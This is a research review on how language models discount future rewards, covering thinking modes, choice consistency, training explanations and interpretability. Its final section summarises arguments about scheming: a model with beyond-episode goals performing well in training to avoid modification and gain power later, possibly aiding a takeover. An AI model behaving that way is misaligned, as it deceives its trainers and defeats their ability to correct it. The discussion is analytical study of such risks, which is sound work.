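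### Three comparisons that share a name

| Comparison | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asking an ordinary model to think step by step | One instruction, and the text the model writes in response | GPT-4 with and without the instruction, in Goli and Singh's experiment |
| Switching one model's thinking mode on or off | Whether the model writes long working before it answers | Qwen3-8B in both modes |
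| Comparing a reasoning-trained model with a different model | Training, and often size, age and default settings | o4-mini and GPT-4.1 |

Turning thinking on or off in the same model comes closest to a controlled experiment, because the model's parameters stay the same. But the switch often changes the template or system prompt around the question. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) therefore bases its conclusions about the amount of reasoning on runs that cap the number of thinking tokens, and treats the switch only as a contrast between two modes. Models may also keep reasoning after the user turns thinking off, a problem that *Thinking Inertia* (2026) examines in Qwen3-4B and three larger models.

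The same thinking setting can also produce very different amounts of reasoning in different companies' models. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five models with thinking on and off. Claude used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per call, and Qwen3.5 used 2,639.

A model has had the same training in both modes, so isolating the effect of reasoning training would require asking the same questions of two copies of the model, one from just before the reinforcement learning and one from just after.

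### Thinking on and off in choices about time

*Sparks of Rationality* has the most direct test. It covers Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off, the thinking and instruction-tuned versions of Olmo3-7B, and two Llama 3.1 models that have no thinking mode. All but the 70-billion-parameter Llama have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may be weak evidence about large commercial reasoning models.

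The questions come in two sets. In one set, the later sum is $25, $55 or $85 after a delay of 7 to 180 days, and the sum available today ranges from less than half of it to nearly all of it. The other combines seven pairs of amounts, from $6 against $7 to $40 against $57, with six pairs of dates over six weeks. The researchers then fitted this formula to each model's answers:

share of choices to wait = σ(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r)

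Here d is the extra delay in days, r is the premium for waiting (0.25 for a choice between $20 and $25), and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. For an orderly chooser, b₁ is negative and b₂ is positive, so the chooser needs a larger premium to accept a longer delay.

With thinking on, Qwen3-4B needed less extra money to accept a longer wait, the opposite of the expected pattern. Qwen3-8B showed the expected pattern with thinking on or off. Turning thinking on moved its indifference points, but the researchers don't describe the change as making it more or less patient. In this small group, thinking did not distinguish the orderly models from the disorderly ones, since the thinking version of Olmo3-7B often did worse than the Llama models, which had no reasoning training.

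However, the test can penalise good financial choices. Someone who can earn 5% a year should wait on practically every question. The smallest premium in the six-week set is 17%, and the only possible exception in the other set is $54 today against $55 in 180 days. A model that followed market rates would wait almost every time, so its answers would show no slope for the formula to fit. Some of the models with disorderly results may have been doing roughly this, although Qwen3-4B was not, since its answers did vary with delay. Qwen3-8B produced an orderly pattern only because it turned down some of these generous offers.

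The grid could also have shown whether thinking prevents preference reversals, because it includes the same two-week wait starting today, in two weeks and in four weeks. But the formula uses only the length of the wait, so it treats a choice between today and two weeks from now the same as one between four and six weeks from now.

### Where thinking helped

The same paper found clearer gains when it tested models against four axioms of expected utility theory, which are conditions for rational preferences. Models with thinking enabled satisfied the axioms more often, and the researchers considered models without it too unreliable for the rest of their preference analysis.

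One axiom, continuity, implies that a chooser should switch from a sure amount to a gamble only once as the gamble improves. The model chooses between a sure $20 and a gamble that pays $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise, as p rises from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points. A chooser who wants the most money on average should switch at 50%, where the gamble's average payoff, 10 + 20p dollars, reaches $20. Another axiom, independence, implies that adding the same third outcome to two gambles should not change which one the model prefers. The prompts for both axioms tell the model to maximise its monetary gain.

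These prompts state the goal, so the model's written reasoning only has to work out how to meet it. The *EconEvals* questions, for example, give an interest rate, which ordinary questions about time preferences leave out.

Thinking also changed choices when the prompt gave no goal. Without it, models often chose the gamble at about the same rate whether it was worth more or less than the sure sum. With it, their choices switched sharply where the two were worth the same. Other oddities remained even with thinking on. Qwen3-4B would sell everyday items such as mugs and notebooks for an average of $5.17 but pay $7.89 to buy them, whereas people usually ask more to give up something they own than they would pay for it.

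### Responding to instructions about time

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* reports a more favourable result for reasoning models, but on a different ability. It tested 12 models on a list of eight choices between 20 cents in four weeks and a sum in one week, which started at 20 cents and fell by a cent each time to 13. Each model replied with the number of the first choice on which it would wait for the 20 cents.

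The researchers converted each answer into a discount factor for the three extra weeks. A model that first chooses to wait when the sooner payment is 19 cents gets 19/20, or 0.95. The lowest possible factor is 0.62. They defined manipulability as the difference between the average factor when the prompt said to be future-oriented and the average when it said to be present-oriented. The table shows how three simple choosers would score on this measure.

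| Chooser | Told to be future-oriented | Told to be present-oriented | Manipulability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows both instructions fully | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Always patient | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Always impatient | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 |

Of the twelve models, only the two that the researchers classed as having reasoning ability, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, came close to the maximum of 0.33. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial, while Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the same question varied widely. GPT-4o discounted more steeply, not less, when told to be future-oriented.

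Manipulability measures how much a model responds to an instruction. The always-patient and always-impatient choosers in the table both score zero. A high score means that a user can make the model more or less patient, but it doesn't show how patient the model is without instructions. The nearest evidence on that default comes from a prompt telling the models to act as an AI agent, under which DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini both favoured later rewards. They also leaned towards later rewards as a finance minister and towards sooner ones in a national disaster.

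The list couldn't be used to distinguish a patient model from a moderately impatient one anyway. Waiting three more weeks for 20 cents instead of 19 is a return of 5.3%, or more than 140% a year with compounding. Anyone with a continuously compounded discount rate below about 89% a year should wait, so all 16 models in *EconEvals*, with rates between 3.8% and 11.4%, should give the same answer.

The reply format may also have favoured the reasoning models. They can reason in a separate stage before giving the number, while an ordinary model has to produce it immediately. A more patient chooser gives a lower number, so GPT-4o may have moved in the wrong direction because it associated "future-oriented" with later questions on the list.

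Another prompt included the instruction to think step by step without showing the steps. An ordinary model that is allowed to reply only with a number cannot write out intermediate steps, so this prompt tests the wording of the instruction more than the effect of reasoning.

The split between the groups is also unclear. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B have thinking modes, but the researchers list no reasoning ability for either and don't say whether thinking was on. In the abstract, they also mention a comparison with a sample of human decision-makers, but they give no size or results for that sample in the findings, and in the conclusion they suggest adding human data in future research.

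Other evidence doesn't show that reasoning models handle time better in general. In *EconEvals*, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 had nearly identical discount rates and the same reliability. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with survey answers from 53 countries, using a formula that values a reward A after t years as

V = β·δᵗ·A

A β below 1 means extra weight on getting money immediately, and δ is the share of its value that a reward keeps for each further year of delay. The models were near the patient end on both. But the answers of o3-mini, a reasoning-trained OpenAI model, implied a δ above 1, as did those of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek. Taken literally, a δ of 1.05 means that $100 in two years is worth more than $104 in one. GPT-4.1's rate of 4.1% in *EconEvals* corresponds to a δ of about 0.96, so the form of the question mattered more here than reasoning training did.

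### Switching reasoning on in other kinds of choice

Two 2026 experiments with newer models switched reasoning on and off, or varied its amount, and tested preferences unrelated to time. *Incoherent Values?* used its ladders of increasingly strong statements. For each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement, the researchers plotted how often the model chose the ladder's statement at each of seven steps. A curve passes only if that rate never falls as the statements get stronger. The table shows the share of curves that passed for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

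| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, and the smallest model with reasoning outscored both larger models without it. The gain is unlikely to come from arithmetic, since the researchers built the ladders mainly around differences that are hard to count. Working through a comparison in words may help a model notice what matters in it. The prompts also differed between the two modes, so the wording could account for some of the improvement. With reasoning on, between a quarter and two fifths of the curves still failed, though the test is harsh because a single small dip fails a curve.

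In the second experiment, described earlier, models chose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one. It tested four models, each at the lowest and highest reasoning settings, and included 8 control pairs in which one gamble was plainly better. For each pair, the model chose between the gambles and priced each one in separate calls.

The measure of inconsistency is the chance that a randomly drawn choice and a randomly drawn pair of prices disagree. If s is the share of choices for the safer gamble, and q is the chance that its price is higher, this is

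s(1 − q) + (1 − s)q

Suppose a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time. If the two answers are independent, they disagree 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35, or 59%, of the time. Some of that disagreement could come from random variation in both answers. But at least 45% of the pairs must disagree no matter how the answers are paired, because 80% and 35% are 45 points apart.

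| Averages for the main prompt format | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Minimum that random variation cannot explain | 34.2% | 27.1% |
| Remainder | 14.2% | 3.6% |

The part that could be random variation fell by three quarters, while the part that random variation can't explain fell by only about a fifth. More reasoning made the models more consistent within each task, but they still tended to rank the gambles one way when choosing and the other way when pricing. Every model improved, Claude the most and GPT-5.5 the least. The models rarely contradicted themselves on the control pairs, so they could compare gambles when one was plainly better.

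If reasoning has the same effect on choices about time, a model could score higher for reliability in *EconEvals* even though its choices still contradict its prices.

### What written working can settle

*Sparks of Rationality* reproduces Qwen3-8B's reasoning on a choice between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. The model calculates that $100 invested at 0.05% a day would grow to $100.05 by tomorrow, and concludes that waiting is better. It wrongly equates 0.05% a day with 6% a year (compounded, it is about 20%), but the mistake doesn't affect the comparison. It then treats the lack of an interest rate in the question as a problem, goes back and forth, and answers "Indifferent".

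A better reasoner would have stopped earlier, because no bank pays 5% in a day, so the missing interest rate doesn't matter. Written reasoning can settle questions that state the rate and questions like this one, where every plausible rate leads to the same answer.

Step-by-step reasoning helps much less when plausible interest rates lead to different choices. Someone who can earn 4% should wait for $106 in a year, and someone who can earn 8% should take $100 now, but arithmetic on those two sums can't show which person is asking. A model advising a user could at least ask what the user's savings earn. Buchanan and Foster make the general point that when economic goals conflict, preference settles the tradeoff and analysis can't, so a model may reason well and still have no stable preference.

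One explanation in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* shows how a calculation can hide this gap. An assistant switched at question 3, where the choice was 18 cents in one week or 20 in four. It calculated that waiting paid about 3.7% a week and said anyone with a lower weekly discount rate should switch there. But someone whose rate was below about 1.75% a week should already have switched at question 2. The assistant calculated the return on waiting but did not defend its choice of threshold, which was equivalent to more than 500% a year.

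A model's written reasons may also have little to do with its answer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found this when they let the Qwen models write brief reasoning before answering. Playing the heroin user, Qwen3-4B wrote that it would prefer $14 today to $280 in 19 days, then answered "later". On another item, it chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days but waited for $925, though it gave the same reason for preferring the $47 both times. The switch at $925 looks like an indifference point, but the model's reasoning doesn't explain it. Small models may be especially prone to this mismatch, and long reasoning training might reduce it.

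Gambles are easier to work out in writing, because a simple rule can answer them from the numbers in the question. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, had models choose between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20, then estimated the sure amount each model treated as equal to the gamble. For OpenAI's full-size models, that amount rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. They attribute newer models' greater consistency to choosing whichever option has the higher average payoff.

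The OpenAI models in that comparison ran without a separate thinking stage, although some prompts asked them to explain their thinking first, so the change doesn't depend on long hidden reasoning before the answer. Reasoning training could have taught the newer models to calculate even in ordinary replies, but GPT-5.1 differs from GPT-4.1 in many other ways that could also explain the change.

Even with gambles, stronger models differ in their attitude to risk. Claude Opus 5, tested with its default reasoning, remained more cautious than the other leading models and more sensitive to how the choices were presented. Its estimated value for the gamble differed by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts were all in one prompt or in separate ones. This made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

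A discount rate may be even less likely to converge, since the numbers in the question don't supply one. The moral-judgement experiment offers tentative support for this. Agreement between the five models was 0.78 with thinking off and 0.79 with it on, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On the same questions, thinking made three of the models less likely to change their verdict when the demographic details of a case changed, and made none more likely to.

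## Why would training change how a model discounts?

Training could change a model's discounting in at least five ways. It could make the model better at copying people, better at arithmetic, or more consistent in the role of an adviser. Reinforcement learning could pass on the discounting built into its reward formula. A model that learns to plan further ahead could look more patient without valuing the future any differently.

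| Explanation | What training changes | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | How well the model reproduces human choices | Steep, hyperbolic discounting with preference reversals |
| Calculation | How well it compares an offer with an interest rate | Low rates, the same at every delay |
| Role | What it takes its job to be | Rates that depend on whose money it is |
| Training objective | The weight on later rewards during training | Rates that follow the trainer's setting |
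| Limited planning | How many moves ahead it looks | Short-sighted play in long tasks, no effect on single choices |

### Imitation

A base model learns to predict what people write, including about money. If assistants still partly imitate that writing, more capable models should discount more like people. Consistent with this, Mazeika and colleagues found that hyperbolic curves fit models' choices better as the models became more capable, and Bini and colleagues found that several large models took $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Models' discount rates fit this prediction less well. Most models in *EconEvals* discount at roughly the rate that savings and investments pay, and those that took the Kirby questionnaire were several times more patient than its human respondents.

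Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, compared people's choices between earlier and later money with the probabilities that Llama 3 70B Instruct, an assistant from Meta, gave to the same options. The questions came from two experiments, one with 221 people and one with 12,906. The model's probabilities explained 4% of the variation in people's choices in the smaller experiment and 3% in the larger one.

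This assistant's own answers matched people's poorly, but its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a prompt, predicted people's choices far better. A regression on the activations explained 66.5% and 98% of the variation in those choices. A small neural network trained on the human answers, using only the features of each question, explained nearly as much, at 60.6% and 94%. The activations may therefore contain little more than a good record of the question, so the regression doesn't show that the assistant represents what people would choose.

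People who avoid risk tend to be more patient, but Leng and Nguyen (2025), in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, also found a mismatch here, with the opposite link in several language models. They identified a direction in the models' activations that corresponds to taking more or less risk with lotteries, then shifted the activations along it. Shifting towards risk-seeking lowered the discount rate, and shifting towards caution raised it. This would make sense if the models treat a delayed payment as one that might not arrive, because a model more willing to take risks would then be more willing to wait.

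### Calculation

A model that compares every offer with a bank's interest rate will have a low discount rate and switch from one option to the other at a single point. Newer models do this more reliably, but probably not mainly because they are better at arithmetic, since even inconsistent models in *EconEvals* could apply a stated rate.

More capable models make better use of the information in a question. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a sum of $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts gave a time horizon and told the model to pick the option with the greatest benefit for that horizon. With a horizon of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 arrives in time. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose it practically every time, while Qwen3-4B chose it 24% of the time.

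The researchers attribute the Claude models' success to a crude cutoff, because these models took the $20,000 at every horizon under ten years and the larger sum at ten years. But correct reasoning would produce the same pattern, since the larger sum arrives at ten years. There is better evidence for a crude rule at horizons of 20 and 50 years, where Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, but not Opus 4.7, became sensitive to the order of the options.

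The strongest models followed the financial calculation less consistently when the prompt gave no horizon. Waiting ten years for $100,000 instead of taking $20,000 in six months earns about 18% a year, so anyone using market rates should wait. GPT-5.4 waited 62.5% of the time and Opus 4.7 waited 81%, though both always waited when the later payment was $300,000.

Training on arithmetic might also produce human-like discounting, even if the training data contains no human choices. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths built a tiny model, Arithmetic-GPT, with about 10 million parameters, and trained it on a million equations and nothing else. One example is 0.8 × 1 + 0.8² × 10 = 7.2, which is the present value of $1 after one period and $10 after two, if value falls by a fifth each period. They then wrote the questions from the two human experiments as equations, fed them to the model and used its activations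 to predict what people chose.

| Predictor of people's choices | 221 people | 12,906 people |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic numbers | 67.8% | 95.5% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, evenly spread numbers | 64.0% | 96.1% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic numbers but corrupted answers | 60.7% | 80.1% |
| Arithmetic-GPT before training | 10.8% | 21.1% |
| Hyperbolic formula | 53.4% | 36.1% |

"Realistic" here means that large and small amounts appeared about as often as they do in everyday life, as estimated partly from debits from British bank accounts. Zhu and colleagues suggest that learning to calculate with such numbers can produce human-like biases, even without language. In the version with realistic numbers, the activations for discount factors also followed a hyperbola, with distant times represented more similarly than near ones.

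If they are right, a hyperbolic curve in a language model is not proof of imitation. But the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Arithmetic-GPT doesn't make any choices itself. The regression can use up to 960 activations per question, whereas the hyperbolic formula has one adjustable number. The version with corrupted answers still explains most of the variation, so much of the fit doesn't depend on correct arithmetic.

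The equations may also have already contained some of the human pattern. Zhu and colleagues set the discount factor at 0.85 a year and gave 0.99 as the daily equivalent, but a factor of 0.99 a day leaves under 3% of a reward's value after a year, not 85%. If questions about days used the daily factor and questions about years used the annual one, the inputs already had much steeper discounting for short delays than for long ones.

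### Role

An assistant that chooses for a user will probably give the usual advice from personal finance guides, which is to wait if the return beats a savings account. When asked for its own preference, the same assistant has no savings account to consider and may answer on some other basis.

Of the two main studies, *EconEvals* has the model choose for a user, and *Utility Engineering* has it state its own preference. This difference could be why GPT-4o's discounting looked steeper and more hyperbolic in *Utility Engineering*, although the studies also used different sums, delays and curve-fitting methods.

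Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked models eight versions of an investment question. The versions presented the decision-maker as, for example, a household head, an individual or a committee, or asked for a particular style of reasoning. Some models' share of long-term choices moved by more than 20 percentage points across the versions, while others barely changed. Most models' choices were consistent with the stated horizon more often when a committee was deciding than when the prompt described the decision as personal.

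Some models may have no default time preference that a role could change. When the prompt stated no horizon, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year option every time it was listed second and 23% of the time when it was listed first. Its overall rate of 62% is therefore weak evidence of mild patience.

A model's answers to direct questions can also differ from its behaviour in a task. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. In 15 sets of questions about sharing money and paying for environmental benefits, all three models valued another person's payoff about as much as their own. When they played games for tokens against a partner, they gave the partner's payoff almost no weight. These results concern generosity, but a model's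 answers about waiting could similarly differ from what it does while pursuing a goal.

### The discount factor in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model to collect as much reward as possible over a series of steps, and many versions count later rewards for less. The trainer sets a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the model learns to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

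where r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. *Learning When to Plan* (2025), which trains language-model agents to decide when to plan, includes such a factor in its formal definition of the agent's environment.

At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of its full value. This is exponential discounting by step rather than by calendar time. Those 100 steps last less than two minutes if each takes a second, and more than three months if each is a day of trading. For an agent that acts once a year, a factor of 0.99 is a discount rate of about 1% a year.

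In reasoning training, a step is usually a single token, and the reward normally comes only after the final answer. A discount factor of 0.99 per token would make a correct answer after 1,000 tokens of working worth about 0.004% of an immediate one, so the model would learn to answer at once. GRPO, the method that DeepSeek published and used for its reasoning models, avoids this by giving every token in an answer the same credit, based on how that answer scored against the model's other answers to the same problem. This is equivalent to a discount factor of 1, or no discounting. The companies behind leading commercial models generally don't publish such settings.

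Even a discount factor (γ) below 1 would not obviously affect a model's answers about money. Replying "later" takes as many steps as replying "now", so the training reward arrives equally soon either way, whatever delay the question describes. A model that learned to finish quickly might conceivably generalise this into a preference for early payment, but there seems to be no published test of the idea. A researcher could test it by training two copies of a small model, changing only γ, and asking both the same questions about money.

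### Limited planning

An agent that takes 3 tokens now and loses 5 in the next round may care little about the next round, or it may not have worked out what would happen then. Either explanation fits a single choice, but a pattern of choices can distinguish them.

Suppose one agent always looks ahead but values the next round half as much as the current one, while another values both rounds equally but looks ahead on only half of its decisions. Each can take 3 tokens now, but doing so causes a loss in the next round.

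| Loss in the next round | Counts the next round at half value | Looks ahead half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | Always takes the 3 tokens | Always takes them |
| 5 tokens | Always takes them | Takes them half the time |
| 8 tokens | Never takes them | Takes them half the time |

The discounting agent counts a loss of 5 as 2.5 and a loss of 8 as 4, so it changes its choice when the loss is large enough. The agent that often fails to look ahead is as likely to overlook a loss of 8 as a loss of 5.

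Abels and colleagues use this difference to separate the two. Their games last one to five rounds, and in each round the model chooses a number from 0 to 10, such as how many tokens to contribute to a shared fund. The prompt discloses the rule that the partner follows, so the model could in principle work out every consequence. The probability that it makes a particular choice is

P = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)·p_full + ω·p_one] + ε/11

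Here p_full is the probability of that choice for a player who considers all remaining rounds and multiplies the value of what follows by δ at each step. p_one is the probability for a player who considers only the current round. ω is the share of decisions made by considering only the current round, and ε is the chance of picking one of the 11 numbers at random. Both players also make errors and may tend to repeat their last move.

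For each game, the researchers ran 100 of the 500 scenarios ten times each to measure how much a model's choices vary, which helps estimate its errors, including ε. Their starting assumptions favour patient, far-sighted play, with an average δ of 0.8 and an average ω of 0.2. Where the choices are uninformative, the estimates will stay near those values.

The paper reports what each model values but gives no separate estimates of δ or ω for Gemma, Muse and Qwen, so it doesn't show which model discounts most or plans least. The models' behaviour in the games correlated with priorities stated in the prompt at 0.92 for Gemma, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.85 for Muse. The full formula also predicted new choices better than one that assumed near-perfect planning, but the second formula left out several kinds of imperfection at once. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a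 unique split between preferences and decision-making.

One of their checks avoids the problem by using only final rounds, where there is nothing left to plan for. The models still earned more for themselves than their answers to the direct questions predicted, so poor planning can't fully explain the gap.

Evidence from another game suggests that the failure to look ahead can be severe. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed the future moves that models considered in their written reasoning and tested whether these explained the moves they made. A formula that used only the position right after the model's own move predicted its choices best. The fitted discount factor for positions further ahead was nearly zero for every model. By contrast, in earlier research, a formula that searched ahead predicted people's moves better than one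 that did not.

If a discount factor near zero reflected a time preference, a reward two moves away would be almost worthless to the model, which is hard to reconcile with models that wait a year for an extra $6. More likely, the models wrote out future moves without using them. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) similarly treats step-by-step reasoning as a greedy method, which picks whatever looks best at the current step. On that view, longer reasoning alone wouldn't make an agent far-sighted.

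### Time preference inside a model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for time preference inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 36 layers. Four methods pointed to layers 17 to 35. One method used a simple classifier to tell from the activations whether an answer was long-term or immediate. At layer 26, the classifier was right 99.2% of the time.

Reading information accurately from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it, so the researchers also changed the activations. In one example, two prompts were identical except for a sentence setting a time horizon of eight months. The model chose $20,000 in six months with the sentence and $500,000 in ten years without it. The researchers then copied activations from the run with the sentence into the run without it, one layer at a time. Copying at layer 20 had little effect, but copying at layer 24 switched the answer to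 the $20,000.

This locates where the model applies a deadline, which is different from how patient it is. To change its patience, the researchers took the average difference between the activations for long-term and immediate answers and added a multiple of it to the model's activations as it ran. At layer 22, this made long-term answers about 3.4 times more likely relative to immediate ones. Subtracting the difference instead favoured immediate answers, and using too large a multiple degraded the writing. The effect was weaker at layer 26, even though the classifier worked best there.

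The researchers call this evidence suggestive. The figure of 3.4 comes from 20 test prompts and reflects the average probability of each token in an answer, not how many choices changed. The layers aren't specific to time, because the same region also holds information about how reliable a chain of reasoning has been.

In nine Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the relevant layers sat 60% to 70% of the way through the network, so their relative position hardly depended on size. Assistant training seems to matter more for how the model uses the information. The original Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year option more often as the stated horizon grew, from 34% at three months to 92% at five years, even though the money would have come too late. At horizons of one to five years, the 2507 version, which is the same size, mostly picked whichever option came first. The study didn't include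 Qwen3-4B-Base, so it can't show whether the internal representation comes from pretraining or later training.

### Which explanations can the data separate?

Limited planning can't explain a model's choice between $100 now and $106 in a year, because the question states both outcomes and the model has no later steps to anticipate. Limited planning does matter when researchers infer an agent's patience from its actions over many steps.

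Imitation can't easily explain why so many models have discount rates close to market interest rates, but it remains a good explanation for the reversals on the $110 question, because that question is famous. Offering models $83 today or $91 tomorrow, then delaying both options by a month, would show whether the reversals persist with unfamiliar numbers. There is no evidence for or against the training objective as an explanation.

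The calculation and role explanations are the hardest to tell apart, since good arithmetic and conventional advice lead to the same answers in *EconEvals*. The role explanation has slightly more support because models could apply a stated interest rate long before they behaved as if they had one of their own. A direct test would give the same models the same 240 offers twice, once with the money going to a user and once with the model choosing for itself.

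## What do these trends imply for how far ahead future agents' goals will reach?

Measured discount rates don't show how far ahead an agent's goals will reach. Most of the models in *EconEvals* discount by 4% to 8% a year, so they value a result due at the end of a day's work almost as much as one due now. Whether a model cares about anything that happens after its work is over is a separate question, and it is the one that matters for the fear that an AI system might deceive the people who train it.

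### Episodes and the goals that outlast them

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asked whether advanced AI systems might perform well in training as a way to gain power later. His answer depends on the length of an episode, the period over which training directly pushes a model to care about the consequences of its actions. If nothing that happens more than ten minutes after an action affects how training adjusts the model, the episode is at most ten minutes long. An episode also can't be longer than the training run. A beyond-episode goal concerns outcomes after the episode ends.

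Training can still produce a longer-term goal without directly rewarding it. A model trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes might learn to want gold coins in general, and it could still collect just as many during training. Carlsmith compares this to evolution. Some people care about the next trillion years, but evolution has run for only a few billion and so can't have selected for that concern.

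Developers often use "episode" more loosely. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, defines an episode as one complete attempt at a task. Training can lead an agent to act in ways that benefit later episodes of this kind. Carlsmith describes experiments by Krueger and colleagues (2020) in which an agent chose each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. Each day was its own episode, so an agent trained only on that day's reward should always take the point. Agents trained with a standard policy-gradient method did so. But some agents trained with Q-learning, which estimates the average reward that follows each action, chose to give about 90% of the time. Days of giving mostly followed other days of giving, so these agents tended to receive 10 points on days when they gave. The algorithm credited those points to that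 day's giving, although they came from the previous day's.

Beyond-episode goals matter because they can give a model a reason to hide what it wants. Suppose an AI takeover will become possible in six months. A model that wants only a high reward within a one-hour episode gains nothing from helping with the takeover, and it would reveal other systems' plans if that got it more reward. Now suppose a model wants as many gold coins as possible over all time. If it pursues the coins openly, training will alter it, and the future may contain fewer coins. It might do better to behave exactly as its trainers wish until they can no longer change it. Carlsmith calls a model that plays along to gain power later a schemer.

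Besides having a long-term goal, a schemer must understand that it is in training and conclude that performing well is the best route to power. Carlsmith's rough personal estimate was about a 25% chance of substantial scheming for a goal-directed model that understood its situation, was somewhat more capable than people and had standard training on long real-world tasks.

### Goals, planning and the length of tasks

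An agent's goal horizon is how far into the future the outcomes it cares about lie. Its planning ability is how well it works out the later effects of its actions. A chess program can look many moves ahead without having any goals beyond the end of the game, and a person who can't plan a week ahead can still care deeply about the climate in 2100.

The task time horizon also measures ability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, estimates how long a human expert needs for each of its tasks, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, though METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

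Figures this large rest on few tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those. The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

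METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

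None of these measurements concerns what a model values. *The Horizon Gap* reports that the same model completes longer tasks when developers improve the software around it, so a model's task time horizon can grow without any change to the model itself.

### From discount rates to scheming

An argument that the trends in discounting make scheming more likely needs four premises:

1. Discounting changes as models grow and as developers train them further.
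2. The preference that researchers measure is the model's own.
3. That preference carries over from questions about money to an agent's actions.
4. An agent's concern for later outcomes extends past the end of the episode.

### Does discounting change with scale and training?

In *EconEvals*, newer and larger models were more coherent but not steadily more patient, so there is little evidence that patience will keep rising.

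For long-term goals, however, coherence could matter more. Suppose an agent reconsiders a project every morning and carries on 95% of the time. The chance that it is still working on the project after 30 mornings is 21%. If it carries on 99.9% of the time, the chance is 97%. An agent could therefore become able to pursue much longer-term goals as its choices become more consistent, even if its discount rate stayed the same.

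This only partly supports the premise, because reliability scores mostly reflect inconsistent choices between offers of nearly equal value. A model that chooses inconsistently between $100 now and $106 in a year may still make the same choice every time when one project is worth ten times the alternative.

### What a discount rate does over the length of a task

There are about 8,766 hours in a year. For an agent that discounts at 5.3% a year, the rate of Claude 4.5 Opus in *EconEvals*, an outcome 16 hours away keeps

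exp(−0.053 × 16/8,766) = 0.9999

of its value, or 99.99%. At 11.3%, Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate, it keeps 99.98%. The table extends the calculation to longer delays. GPT-4's rate compounds once a year, and the last row shows a rate chosen so that an outcome one day away counts for 1%.

| Discount rate | 16 hours | 30 days | 1 year | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% a year (Claude 4.5 Opus) | 99.99% | 99.6% | 95% | 59% |
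| 11.3% a year (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) | 99.98% | 99.1% | 89% | 32% |
| 119% a year (GPT-4 in 2023) | 99.9% | 94% | 46% | 0.04% |
| 4.6 per day | 5% | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

Over 16 hours, the first two rates produce discounts that differ by about a hundredth of a percentage point, which could hardly affect anything an agent does within a task of that length. Even the heroin users in the 1999 questionnaire study, with k = 0.025 per day, would value an outcome 16 hours away at 98% of an immediate one. The rate of 4.6 per day, which is ln(100), is more than 30,000 times as steep as Claude 4.5 Opus's.

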